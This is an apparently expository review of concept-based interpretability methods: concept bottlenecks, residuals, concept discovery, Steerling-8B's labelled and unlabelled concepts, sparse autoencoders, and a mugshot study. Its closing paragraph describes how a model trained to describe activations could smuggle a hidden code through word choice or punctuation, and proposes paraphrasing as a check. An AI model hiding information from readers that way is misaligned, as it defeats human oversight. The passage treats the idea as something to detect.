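On the animals, the residual model is much more accurate than the linear classifier that uses the true concepts, so its outputs very probably depend on information beyond the nine concepts. On the birds, the 22 true concept values allow 84.9% accuracy, far more than any model reaches from the photographs, because the labels describe the species. The hard model's low accuracy therefore comes mostly from mistakes in predicting the concepts, not from missing ones, and the same is probably true of Espinosa Zarlenga's bird experiment. A side channel can help here by carrying evidence about the species that the concept predictions lost, so the birds are a poor test of what side channels do for incomplete concept sets.

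The residual model also responded well to corrections. On the bird data, its accuracy rose above 90% once it had all the true concept values, higher than the linear classifier's accuracy with the same values. It also did better than the concept embedding model when a user corrected only a few concepts.

The training term mattered most when the residual was large. With 20 residual units, correcting concepts affected the model's accuracy even without the term. With 500 units and no term, accuracy hardly changed however many concepts Marcou and colleagues corrected, although the model predicted concepts about as well as before. When they added the term, corrections affected accuracy again.

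It is less clear how much updating the residual contributes, because the other models in the table differ from this one in several ways. Marcou and colleagues point out that a concept and a residual unit can rise and fall together across photographs even when the model predicts little covariance between them for any single photograph. Correcting the concept would then leave the residual almost unchanged, as in an ordinary side channel.

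## Can the missing concepts be found and named?

A side channel can restore a model's accuracy, but it contains only unlabelled numbers. ELUDE's unlabelled features have the same problem, although some seemed to respond to recognisable things such as castle-like buildings. A residual can become part of an explanation only after someone finds a pattern in it, names the pattern, and shows that the name helps predict the network's output.

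### The find-name-refit loop

Most attempts follow some version of this loop, and each step has its own way of going wrong:

1. **Fit a concept surrogate and collect the inputs where it disagrees with the network.** If the probes or labels are poor, many of the disagreements have nothing to do with a missing concept.
2. **Look for a pattern in them.** With enough possible traits to consider, some trait will be more common among the disagreements by chance.
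3. **Name the pattern.** People may see different things in the same images, and researchers may see what they expected to see.
4. **Have other people label new inputs, using only the name.** If the labellers often disagree with one another, the name is too vague. If they know the network's outputs, their labels may simply copy them.
5. **Refit the surrogate with the new concept.** A flexible surrogate can fit its training data better with any extra column of numbers, including a meaningless one.
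6. **Check that fidelity rises on fresh inputs.** Researchers who reuse the same test inputs in every round will gradually pick concepts that happen to suit those inputs.

In the earlier example of 100 animal images, ear shape and tail length allow a fidelity of at most 80%. For the 20 images with floppy ears and long tails, the network outputs "dog" ten times and "fox" ten times. If someone notices that the ten "dog" images all show a collar and the ten "fox" images don't, adding "has a collar" to the concept set raises the ceiling to 90%, even if it helps with none of the other images. But perhaps the network is responding to the living rooms in which the collared dogs were photographed. The gain in fidelity would be the same, so someone would have to edit the collars out of the photographs to find out.

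The loop can also stall. In the coin-flip model, a researcher who tried the missing concepts one at a time might discard every one.

### Searching for a complete set

Yeh and colleagues avoid trying concepts one at a time by searching for a whole set at once. Their method adjusts all the concept directions, along with the small network that turns concept scores back into activations, to maximise

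average log-probability of the right class + R

The first part rewards completeness. R is meant to make the concepts understandable:

R = λ<sub>1</sub> × (similarity of each concept to its closest image patches) − λ<sub>2</sub> × (similarity between different concepts)

The λ<sub>1</sub> term favors concepts whose matching patches form a tight group, which a person can then inspect and name. The λ<sub>2</sub> term penalizes finding the same concept twice. But patches with similar activations don't always look alike to people. Yeh and colleagues point out that if a nearly complete set of concepts makes no sense to anyone, the network may be using concepts that are hard to explain.

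Their objective, like their completeness score, relies on the true labels. Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, use the network's own outputs instead. Their method minimises

½‖A − UW<sup>T</sup>‖² + λ · KL(h(A) ‖ h(UW<sup>T</sup>))

A holds the network's activations for a set of images, W the concept directions, and U the strength of each concept in each image. The first term is the reconstruction error, the only quantity that older methods such as CRAFT and ICE minimise. In the second term, h applies the final layer and converts its scores to probabilities. The KL divergence measures how much these probabilities change when the rebuilt activations replace the originals. This matters because a small reconstruction error can change the output a great deal if it lies in a direction that the final layer weights heavily.

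Bhusal and colleagues tested this on images that a ResNet-34 classified correctly. Activations rebuilt from CRAFT's concepts led to the right class for only 40% of the images of trains, while those rebuilt from FACE's concepts did so for every image in all the classes compared. The improvement in the full set of probabilities was less consistent. On ImageNet, the average divergence fell from 0.240 with CRAFT to 0.220 with FACE for the ResNet-34, and from 0.400 to 0.221 for MobileNetV2.

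These gains may be partly an artefact of the fitting. FACE adjusts each image's concept values to reproduce the network's output on that image, so the values can encode that output, much like the hidden codes described earlier. Images left out of the fitting would give a fairer test. Bhusal and colleagues also note that they haven't tested whether people can understand the concepts.

### Replacing the residual one word at a time

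Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models*, start with a list of words and add to it. They use CLIP, which represents images and words as directions in the same space, so any direction that improves a classifier can be compared with a dictionary. Their method has four steps:

1. Score how well each word on the starting list fits each image, and train a linear classifier on the scores.
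2. Add some unnamed directions, and train them to correct what the word-based classifier gets wrong while its weights stay fixed. The words thus get the first chance to explain each class, as in ELUDE.
3. Replace one unnamed direction with a new one, and train it both to improve the classifier and to stay close to a few words from a large list of candidate nouns and adjectives.
4. Retrain the remaining unnamed directions, and repeat until none are left.

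In one example, the starting words couldn't separate honeybees from dragonflies, and the method added "nectar". In another, it added "rough", which helped distinguish hawthorn fruit from peaches.

On six datasets, the added concepts raised average accuracy from 58.1% to 70.1%, closing about 63% of the gap to an unrestricted linear classifier, which reached 77.1%. On the Caltech birds, they raised accuracy from 59.9% to 62.4%, closing only 21% of the gap. Shang and colleagues suggest that common words can't capture the subtle differences between similar species, and that such tasks need a specialised list of candidate concepts.

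Other researchers, including those who built the LF-CBM and LaBo models, ask a language model for the concepts. Shang and colleagues compared both models with their own on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs of 10 and 100 kinds of object.

| Source of concepts | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language model (LF-CBM) | 86.8% (143 concepts) | 67.5% (892) |
| Language model (LaBo) | 87.5% (300) | 67.4% (2,000) |
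| Starting list plus residual search | 88.0% (247) | 67.9% (387) |
| Unrestricted linear classifier | 88.6% | 70.0% |

The three concept-based models differ little in accuracy, but the residual search needed far fewer concepts on CIFAR-100, adding only 15 words to a starting list of 372. A language model can suggest what people usually write about an object, but it has no information about what a particular network learned from its training images unless someone supplies it.

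All these figures measure accuracy against the true labels, so we don't know whether fidelity to any network rose. The names are also uncertain, because the search pulls each direction towards the closest words available, even if none fits well. Shang and colleagues found that a weak pull left the directions far from any word, while a strong pull kept the search from finding useful directions. Random concepts can also support good accuracy, so a useful control would be to add 15 randomly chosen words instead.

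Information that leaks through a concept can also be used to find new concepts. In *Hierarchical Concept-Based Interpretable Models*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) start with a concept embedding model, whose numbers for "contains vegetables" may also encode whether the vegetables are onions or carrots. They train a sparse autoencoder on these numbers and treat each of its units as a possible sub-concept. They then label every training image by whether each unit is active, and train a new model on both the original concepts and the sub-concepts.

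People name the sub-concepts afterwards, by looking at the images that activate each unit most strongly. This saves a lot of labelling, and a user study supported the claim that people can interpret the results. But the model never uses the names, so its accuracy would be the same if they were all wrong. The next section covers Steerling-8B, a language model that also includes discovered concepts.

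### Completeness by means of a leftover

Some discovery methods can account for a network's class scores exactly, whatever concepts they find. Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery (MCD), one of the methods that Kumar and Ahuja tested, is an example. It sorts activations into clusters and represents each cluster by a few directions instead of one. It then adds a final component, the orthogonal complement, which contains everything outside those directions. The activations a(x) are therefore the sum of the parts:

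a(x) = a<sub>1</sub>(x) + … + a<sub>k</sub>(x) + a<sub>rest</sub>(x)

Since the final layer computes a class score as a weighted sum of the activations, the score splits in the same way, apart from a constant:

w · a(x) = w · a<sub>1</sub>(x) + … + w · a<sub>k</sub>(x) + w · a<sub>rest</sub>(x)

Suppose the score for "zebra" is 10, and three concepts contribute 4, 2 and 0.5. The leftover contributes the other 3.5. If we replace the concepts with three random directions that contribute 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, the leftover contributes 9.5 and the total is still 10. The total would be 10 even with no concepts, so it is not evidence that the concepts explain the network. We have to look at the size of the leftover instead.

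MCD does measure this, by calculating how much of a class's weights lies within the concept directions. The 2025 paper *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues) presents a successor, HU-MCD, and illustrates it with a class whose completeness is 0.66. About a third of the measured importance for that class is therefore in the leftover, which has no name.

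HU-MCD starts from segments of images, such as a wheel or a patch of sky, to make the concepts easier to recognise. Grobrügge and colleagues tested this with 41 people, who saw a highlighted part of an image and matched it to one of five concepts, each shown as a group of example images. They compared HU-MCD with MCD and with ACE, an older method that also uses segments.

| Method | Matched to the right concept | Concepts people found recognisable |
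| --- | --- | --- |
| HU-MCD | 70.2% | 67.1% |
| ACE | 42.9% | 45.7% |
| MCD | 31.2% | 50.3% |

MCD's concepts reproduced the network's top class almost perfectly in Kumar and Ahuja's test, but people can barely tell the concepts apart. Grobrügge and colleagues found that the concepts for a given class often look very similar.

For the class "tailed frog", HU-MCD also found a concept few people would have listed in advance, human hands, presumably because people often hold the frogs in photographs.

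### What a network saw in mugshots

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, used a neural network to find missing concepts and had people name them. They studied judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, who decide shortly after an arrest whether a defendant will wait for trial in jail. Using 22,696 cases, they trained the network to predict the judge's decision from the defendant's mugshot alone. In 9,604 other cases, judges jailed the quarter of defendants with the highest predictions 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter with the lowest.

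Ludwig and Mullainathan first tested how much of the variation in the network's predictions could be explained by features that researchers already knew about. They used the defendants' gender, age, race and skin tone, along with ratings of how attractive, competent, dominant and trustworthy the defendants looked. They also asked people to guess which of two defendants a judge had jailed, to capture anything that people notice but can't put into words. Together, these features explained 22.3% of the variation, and gender alone explained 19.5%. These percentages are R² values, which measure how well a linear formula fits a numerical prediction, so we can't compare them directly with the fidelity scores in earlier sections.

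To find out what else the network was using, the researchers first considered heat maps, but one they tried on a network that predicts age highlighted almost the entire face. They therefore trained an image generator on mugshots and used it to make pairs of synthetic faces. They started from one face and gradually changed it in the direction that most altered the predicted chance of jail, while keeping it realistic. In one pair, the predictions were 13% and 41%.

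In a test of the procedure on age, where the answer was known, people who saw pairs of faces made with the age network picked the older face 97.8% of the time. They mentioned age or hair colour in 81.5% of their descriptions.

Ludwig and Mullainathan had other people name the new features, to avoid reading their own ideas into the faces. They showed 54 people 50 pairs of faces each. For each pair, participants guessed which person the network rated as more likely to go to jail, and were then told the answer. Their accuracy started near chance and reached 67% after 30 pairs. Nearly 40% of them then described the same difference, which was how well groomed the person looked.

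A separate group of 343 people rated the real mugshots for grooming. The network predicted a lower chance of jail for better-groomed defendants, and adding the ratings raised the explained variation to 23.6%.

For the second round, the researchers needed faces that differed in predicted risk of jail but not in grooming. They trained a new network on pairs of jailed and released defendants matched for grooming and skin tone, and used it to make new faces. This time about 22% of the comments described a fuller or wider face, which the researchers called "heavy-faced". The original network also predicted a lower chance of jail for heavy-faced defendants.

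| Features used | Variation in predictions explained |
| --- | --- |
| Gender | 19.5% |
| All known features and people's guesses | 22.3% |
| The same, plus "well-groomed" | 23.6% |
| The same, plus "heavy-faced" | 27.3% |

The two new features added five percentage points, nearly twice what all the known features except gender had added. The two were also largely new to people who work in the courts. Ludwig and Mullainathan asked 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society what matters about a defendant's appearance. Only a few mentioned grooming, and one mentioned something like a heavy face. As a final check, the researchers left another 19,009 cases untouched until a journal had accepted the paper, then found similar results in them.

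Still, almost 73% of the variation remained unexplained. Noisy ratings account for a little of this. Two people's grooming scores for the same face had a correlation of only 0.14. If the raters' errors are independent, averaging about 11 scores per face gives a reliability of only about 0.64. Grooming explains 2.5% of the variation by itself, and perfect ratings would raise that to about 4%.

Ludwig and Mullainathan conclude that people saw what the algorithm was "seeing". I think the evidence is weaker than that, because the ratings only correlate with the predictions. The network could be responding to beard length, for example, or to something else that tends to go with good grooming. In their experiment, people made mock bail decisions about faces edited to look more or less groomed, and jailed the less groomed defendants more often. But this tests how people respond to grooming. To test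 the network, someone would have to run it on faces in which only the grooming had changed.

### Chess concepts without names

"Well-groomed" and "heavy-faced" are familiar ideas that nobody had thought to put on the list. Ludwig and Mullainathan acknowledge that their procedure can't produce concepts people don't yet understand, because people have to name what it finds.

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess only by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. They searched its activations for directions that distinguish the lines of play it prefers from worse alternatives. They kept a direction only if a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn the corresponding concept from examples and the concept was more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games.

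Schut and colleagues taught these concepts by example, so no one needed a word for them. Four top grandmasters first tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's moves in such positions, and finally tried new ones. All four did better on the new positions than on the first ones.

This suggests that people can use a network to learn something their vocabulary doesn't cover. With only four players, though, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice or getting used to AlphaZero's style. The study also can't show what share of AlphaZero's play people could learn, because the researchers had already discarded the concepts that were hard to teach.

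### Residuals that have no name

A residual may contain no concept large enough to find. The two new features in the mugshot study added an average of 2.5 percentage points each. At that rate, explaining the rest of the network's predictions would take about 29 more features, and few people could follow an explanation with so many parts.

The data would probably run out first, because each round requires jailed and released defendants who match on every feature found so far. If the features were independent and each split the defendants in half, one defendant in 1,024 would match a given person on ten features, or about 22 of the 22,696 in the training data. About one in a million would match on 20 features. Ludwig and Mullainathan leave open how many rounds are possible.

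In an extreme case, a network might recognise crows by adding up a thousand faint cues of texture and colour, none of which changes the output by itself. The cues may have nothing in common except that they all count towards "crow". We could name their total, but that would only be another name for the network's output, and adding it to the concept set would be like adding the species themselves as concepts.

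A concept can also be easy to name but named wrongly. Bhusal and colleagues used three methods to find the most important concept in a network that recognises grey hair in photographs of celebrities. CRAFT highlighted the hair, ICE the forehead, and FACE other parts of the face. Bhusal and colleagues believe that FACE is right and that the network relies on facial features. If so, someone who saw only CRAFT's result would probably have named the concept "grey hair" and stopped looking. Labels for grey hair would also fit the network's outputs well, since grey hair and older faces usually go together. A researcher could test which feature the network relies on by darkening the hair in some photographs, making the faces look younger in others, and seeing which change alters the output.

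## How much of a language model can named concepts explain?

A bird classifier picks one of 200 species, and a field guide is a reasonable place to start looking for concepts. A language model writes text by predicting tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Steerling-8B, a language model released by the San Francisco company Guide Labs in February 2026, has a vocabulary of 100,281 tokens. It can write about anything, so a list of concepts for such a model has to cover far more than any field guide.

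Even a very long list of topics would leave most of the output unexplained. Suppose a surrogate is given only the topic (evictions) and tone (formal) of a 150-token passage. These values are the same at every position, so it predicts the same token every time. If the model's most common output in the passage appears at 9 of the 150 positions, fidelity can't exceed 6%. A surrogate can do better with concepts whose values change from token to token, but then the list must also include grammar, spelling and position in the sentence.

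There is also no agreed list of concepts to start from. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), the technical report on Steerling-8B, reviews the existing options. One is a dictionary of 40,000 frequent words, but single words can't capture an idea that takes several sentences to express. Other lists cover only one task, such as sorting news into world, sport, business and technology. Algorithms can also find directions in a model's activations, but these may not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

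### Making a list of 33,732 concepts

The company therefore made its own list. A language model tagged 44 million short passages from 6.6 million documents, producing about 14 million different tags. Software sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded about 17,000 whose tags were not closely related. A language model then named the remaining clusters, and near-duplicates were merged. The final list has 33,732 concepts, including about 80 for tone. About 38% of the concepts belong to science, which reflects the documents the company sampled.

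To check that people could understand the concepts, Guide Labs took 100 of them and showed nine people the words most typical of each. In 55% of responses, the person thought the words formed a recognisable concept. Another 27% were borderline, and 17% were negative. In a second test, people rated how well different names fitted the words for 34 concepts. The names from the language model scored 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people and 2.72 or less for the names of similar concepts.

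This is decent evidence that the names fit the clusters, but a good name can still be attached to the wrong passage. The training set was too large to label by hand, so the company trained a small model to label it. When another language model rated a sample of those labels for relevance, they averaged 2.94 out of 5. The company counts a rating of 2 as a success, which means the concept is at least minimally present, so many of the labels Steerling-8B learned from are probably marginal.

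### Three parts that add up to the output

At each position, Steerling-8B computes a list of 4,096 activations, h. In an ordinary language model, the final layer would turn these directly into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Steerling-8B first splits them into three parts:

h = k̂ + û + ε

- **k̂ is the labelled part.** Each of the 33,732 concepts has its own direction in the space of activations. The model predicts how active each concept is, from 0 to 1, multiplies its direction by that number, and adds up the results.
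- **û is the unlabelled part.** It works in the same way, but with 101,196 concepts that the model learns without labels.
- **ε is the residual.** It is whatever remains of h after subtracting the other two.

The final layer computes each token's score as a weighted sum of the activations, so the score splits in the same way:

w · h = w · k̂ + w · û + w · ε

Suppose the token "tenant" has a score of 8. The labelled concepts might contribute 1, the unlabelled concepts 6 and the residual 1. The labelled and unlabelled contributions each split exactly among individual concepts. In the finished model, at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts are active for any token, so a person could in principle read through all the active ones.

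The split is exact because of how the residual is defined, as with the leftover in MCD, and it would be just as exact with random concepts. The three parts add up to the original h, so the finished model gives the same output as it would if the final layer received h directly. Unlike a strict concept bottleneck model, it doesn't force information through the named concepts, and how much they contribute to the output depends on the training.

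Guide Labs trained the model with four losses, which are penalties that training tries to reduce:

| Loss | What it penalises | What it trains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language modelling | poor predictions of hidden tokens | the whole model's ability to write |
| Concept | predicted concepts that differ from the labels | the labelled part |
| Reconstruction | ‖û − (h − k̂<sub>true</sub>)‖² | the unlabelled part |
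| Independence | covariance between k̂ and û | the unlabelled part |

The concept loss has to deal with labels that apply to a whole passage, not to single tokens. It therefore uses the probability that a concept appears at least once:

1 − (1 − k<sub>1</sub>)(1 − k<sub>2</sub>) … (1 − k<sub>n</sub>)

where k<sub>t</sub> is the concept's predicted value at token t. For three tokens with values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, this gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. If the label says that the concept is present, training pushes this number towards 1, and one high value is enough.

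In the reconstruction loss, k̂<sub>true</sub> is what the labelled part would be if every concept matched its label. The loss therefore trains the unlabelled concepts to capture whatever the labelled ones leave out. The independence loss penalises overlap between the two groups, but it detects only linear relationships.

The residual has no loss of this kind in the main training run. Instead, training randomly switches it off, 10% of the time at first and 30% later, so that the model learns not to depend on it. To limit leakage, the company also replaced the predicted concepts with the true labels, always at first and then half of the time. It phased out this replacement in a shorter second stage called mid-training, because a model in normal use has only its own predictions.

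### What "over 84%" includes

According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the release announcement, over 84% of the "token-level contribution" comes from the concept module. The later technical report gives 85.1% before mid-training and 87.6% after it. The formula for a single token is

(|w · k̂| + |w · û|) / (|w · k̂| + |w · û| + |w · ε|)

For "tenant", the headline figure is (1 + 6) / (1 + 6 + 1) = 87.5%. But the labelled concepts contribute only 12.5%, while concepts that had no names during training contribute 75%. The headline figure would be the same if the labelled concepts contributed 6 and the unlabelled ones 1.

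In a smaller model, Guide Labs compressed the table of directions for the unlabelled concepts. The concept module's share fell from about 90% to about 80%, but the labelled concepts matched their names as well as before. A high share may therefore mainly show that the module's unlabelled part has enough capacity to copy the activations.

The formula has two other weaknesses. It ignores signs, so contributions that cancel out still count. If the labelled part adds 5 to a score, the unlabelled part subtracts 5 and the residual adds 1, the concept module's share is 91%, although the final score of 1 equals the residual's contribution. The formula is also applied to each score separately, but the model's choice of token depends on the differences between scores. A concept that adds 3 to every token's score has no effect on the output, but it can raise the share.

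In *Can You See What's Inside?*, Morishige (2026), an outside developer, measured the labelled and unlabelled concepts separately. On the sentence "Python is a popular programming language", the labelled concepts accounted for only 7–18% at each token, and the unlabelled concepts made up most of the rest. The test used only one short sentence. The percentages also seem to describe the model's internal state rather than its output scores, so we can't subtract them from 84%. I still expect the labelled share of the output to be well below half, because the unlabelled part is three times as large and learns to capture whatever the labelled part misses.

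The labelled concepts matched some words in that sentence better than others. For "popular", the most active labelled concept, with a value of 0.98, was related to the words "popular" and "famous". For "Python", it was related to data types in programming, which is relevant but not what most people would have guessed.

A more direct test would keep only k̂ and count how often the model's most likely token stays the same. That would measure the fidelity of a surrogate built on the named concepts alone.

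### Naming the other 101,196

The unlabelled concepts can still help explain the model if someone names them afterwards. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes a simple way to do this by listing the tokens whose scores a concept raises most. One concept raised British spellings, another words for "you" in six languages, and another broken characters. A language model needs concepts like these, but few people would put them on a list of topics.

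The company then scored the labelled and unlabelled concepts for coherence, using measures calculated from the model's own directions. Labelled concepts mostly scored around 0.35–0.45 and unlabelled ones around 0.20–0.30, with a lot of overlap. A language model given each concept's top tokens and name rated the two groups about equally crisp.

These results suggest that many of the unlabelled concepts are meaningful. But a concept's top tokens show only how it affects the output, not when it becomes active. A concept that makes "tenant" and "lease" more likely might be active in text about legal disputes, advertisements for flats, or both. To check a name, people would have to use it to predict where the concept is active in new text, as in the find-name-refit loop.

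### Can the model do without the residual?

When Guide Labs removed the residual from the trained model, the model's scores on several benchmarks changed only slightly. This is better evidence than the 84% figure because it measures the effect on the model's answers. But many of the company's benchmarks are multiple-choice, so the model's token probabilities could change a lot without changing which answer it picks. The test also leaves the unlabelled concepts in place.

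Guide Labs trained a model of about 1.5 billion parameters without a residual from the start, and it performed worse than the version with one. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a text, levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the version with a residual. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance. Its prediction loss was also clearly higher throughout. The concept module's share was 100% only because there was no residual to count.

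*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) reported an earlier, more favourable result. It described a design with no residual and found that models with and without the concept module had almost the same average accuracy on five benchmarks. I put more weight on the later experiment because it changed only the residual. Even 135,000 concepts, three quarters of which could represent anything useful, seem to have left out something the smaller model needed.

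### Larger models

Guide Labs also trained a series of smaller models to see how the concept module changes with scale. They tracked four measures: how well the model detects labelled concepts, how separate the labelled and unlabelled parts are, the concept module's share of the output scores, and how well each labelled concept's top tokens match its name. All four improved as training compute increased, both in models that generate text from left to right and in models like Steerling-8B, which fill in hidden tokens in blocks. Adding the module slightly reduced predictive performance, but the reduction didn't grow with scale.

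Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that larger models were better at detecting concepts and keeping the two parts separate. More training data mainly helped the concepts match their names.

The first three improvements are less surprising, since larger models are usually better at whatever their training rewards. Training directly rewards detection and separation, and the reconstruction loss pushes up the module's share. The match between concepts and names is more interesting because no loss rewarded it in these smaller models. A language model rated this match at 3.77 out of 5 on average for Steerling-8B.

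These trends don't show that the named concepts explain a growing share of the output. The module's share could rise entirely because the unlabelled part gets better at rebuilding the activations. The company had also expected a share of 91.9% for Steerling-8B based on the small models, four percentage points higher than the actual share.

### Do the named concepts drive the output?

A model trained to match concept labels might learn to produce the right concept values while relying mostly on other information to predict the next word. The "tenancy law" value could rise whenever the text is about tenancy law, satisfying the concept loss, while the unlabelled part and the residual determine which words come next. The list of active concepts would then describe the text plausibly but explain the model poorly. Training on the labels makes this harder to notice, because accurate concept values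 become weak evidence of what the model would have used without that training.

The company's main reply is that changing a concept changes what the model writes. In one of Morishige's examples, the model was given a prompt about the most important thing to consider when renting an apartment, and it normally continued with location, schools and transport. With the concept for tenancy law turned up, it wrote about evictions and tenants paying on time. At higher settings, the text became repeated tokens.

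*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) tested this kind of steering on 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. The technical report describes a separate test on 72 concepts. In both tests, a language model rated the text from 0 to 2 on how strongly it expressed the concept and on how well written it was.

| Test | Condition | Concept | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nguyen, 100 concepts | no steering | 0.015 | 1.633 |
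| Nguyen, 100 concepts | steering | 0.783 | 1.371 |
| Guide Labs, before mid-training | no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 |
| Guide Labs, before mid-training | concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 |
| Guide Labs, before mid-training | steering | 1.072 | 0.972 |
| Guide Labs, after mid-training | steering | 1.247 | 1.064 |

Steering works on average. Before mid-training, it brought out the concept slightly more strongly than describing it in the prompt did, but produced much worse text. Guide Labs found that roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly it steered, and linked this to those concepts being less common in the training data.

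The company designed part of mid-training to fix this. It added concepts to the model's activations and rewarded the model for registering them and for using words typical of them. This training probably explains only a small part of the later steering results, which could otherwise look circular. In a short trial, the concept score was 1.208 without the training and 1.244 with it. Text quality improved more, from 0.989 to 1.139.

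I don't think steering fully answers the objection, though. To steer the model, the company adds a concept's direction to the activations, and the final layer turns that direction into higher scores for related words. The company also adjusts the strength for each concept so that the largest effect on any token's score reaches a fixed target. Steering toward tenancy law should therefore produce more words about it even if the model makes little use of that concept in ordinary text. The added direction can also reach the output through the residual if the concept module doesn't detect it.

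Steering is good evidence that the directions mean roughly what their names suggest. To test whether the model relies on them, a researcher would have to remove a labelled concept where it is normally active and see whether the text changes. The company's method for suppressing concepts also directly lowers the scores of words associated with the concept, so it works partly as a word filter. Interchange interventions between ordinary passages would be a stronger test. Even then, a concept might seem unnecessary only because the unlabelled part contains a copy of it.

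### Human-chosen attributes in GPT-2 Small

Most language models have no concept module, so researchers have to look for concepts after training. This can work very well when the task is narrow enough, as Makelov and colleagues showed with GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024).

Makelov and colleagues used the task about Kristi and Juana from Sutter and colleagues' experiments, where the model has to name the person who receives something. A few attributes describe what matters in such a sentence: who the two people are and the order of their names. Makelov and colleagues used labelled attributes to build a "supervised dictionary" of directions in the model's activations, then tested whether these directions could replace the activations and control the model's answers.

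The supervised dictionary approximated the model's computation on this task very well and let the researchers control the model's output. An ordinary language model can therefore be close to concept-decomposable on a small part of its behaviour without being trained to be.

The result resembles CME's success with simple shapes. In both cases, the researchers knew in advance what determined the right answer, and the inputs varied in only a few ways. The result therefore gives little reason to expect a similar list for all the text that GPT-2 Small can write.

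### Sparse autoencoders and what they leave out

Researchers who don't have a list of attributes often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active units. In its basic form, it computes

z = max(0, Wa + b)  and  â = Dz + d

where a is the list of activations, z holds the values of perhaps tens of thousands of units, and â is the reconstruction. Training chooses W, b, D and d to minimise

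‖a − â‖² + λ × (sum of the values in z)

The second term keeps most units at zero. People or language models then name each unit by looking at the texts that activate it. The result is a bit like Steerling-8B's unlabelled part, except that the original model was not trained to organise its activations this way.

The reconstruction error, a − â, serves as the residual. If a researcher adds it back, the model behaves exactly as before, but part of its computation remains unexplained. Without it, the model runs only on what the units captured, and its predictions get worse.

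One common way to report this cost is the share of the loss that the reconstruction recovers:

(L<sub>deleted</sub> − L<sub>rebuilt</sub>) / (L<sub>deleted</sub> − L<sub>original</sub>)

Here L is the model's prediction loss with the activations deleted, rebuilt or left alone. If these losses are 10, 3.2 and 3.0, the reconstruction recovers 97% of the loss. That figure can overstate how complete the reconstruction is, because deleting a whole layer's activations is a very low standard of comparison. In the technical report's fit for ordinary left-to-right models, loss is proportional to compute<sup>−0.06</sup>. On that curve, going from 3.2 to 3.0 takes about three times as much training compute, so the missing 3% could separate two generations of a model.

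Small errors also matter more for language models than for image classifiers. In Kumar and Ahuja's 2026 test on images, the surrogate built from a sparse autoencoder matched the network's top class 99.2% of the time. If a language model's reconstruction matched its top token at the same rate, and the mismatches were independent, only about 45% of 100-token texts would be identical. Language models usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so errors in those probabilities affect the text even when the top token is right.

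A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee useful concepts either. On the sentences about giving, Makelov and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders captured interpretable features, but these were worse than the supervised dictionary at controlling the model. Sometimes the autoencoders missed a concept that affected the output because another concept had a slightly larger effect on the activations. At other times, they split a yes-or-no property into many small features that were harder to interpret. Both problems seem natural for a method trained to reconstruct activations accurately, with no information about which properties matter to people or to the output.

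The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its random starting point, according to work cited by Guide Labs. The company cites a 2026 study in which random baselines matched fully trained autoencoders on tests of finding and editing concepts. Guide Labs is promoting an alternative, so it has an interest in such results, but they fit a pattern from image classifiers, where random concepts also did surprisingly well on standard tests.

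### Putting activations into words

Researchers can also train a language model to describe activations in ordinary sentences, which removes the need for a fixed list of concepts. For example, a description might be that the model is "about to rhyme with the previous line, but expects the reader to object", which a library of 33,732 topics would be unlikely to include. A fluent description can still be wrong. One way to check it is to train a second model to rebuild the activations from the description alone, put the rebuilt activations back into the original model, and measure how much its predictions change. Researchers can test a sparse autoencoder the same way, using activations rebuilt from its units instead of from text.

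A paragraph describing a language model's activations at one position can carry only a small fraction of the bits used to store them. Steerling-8B has 4,096 activations at each position, which take up 65,536 bits at 16 bits each. A description of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,281 can carry at most about 1,660 bits, or 2.5% as much. A second model that rebuilds the activations from the description could still do better than this suggests, because activations follow patterns it can learn and many of their details barely affect the output.

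The text could also carry a hidden code. If training rewards only accurate reconstruction, the describing model might pass on information through word choice or punctuation in ways a reader wouldn't notice, much as a score for "red wing" can reveal the species. One can check for this by having someone paraphrase the description before the second model reads it. If the reconstruction gets much worse even though the meaning is the same, the lost information was in the wording rather than the meaning.
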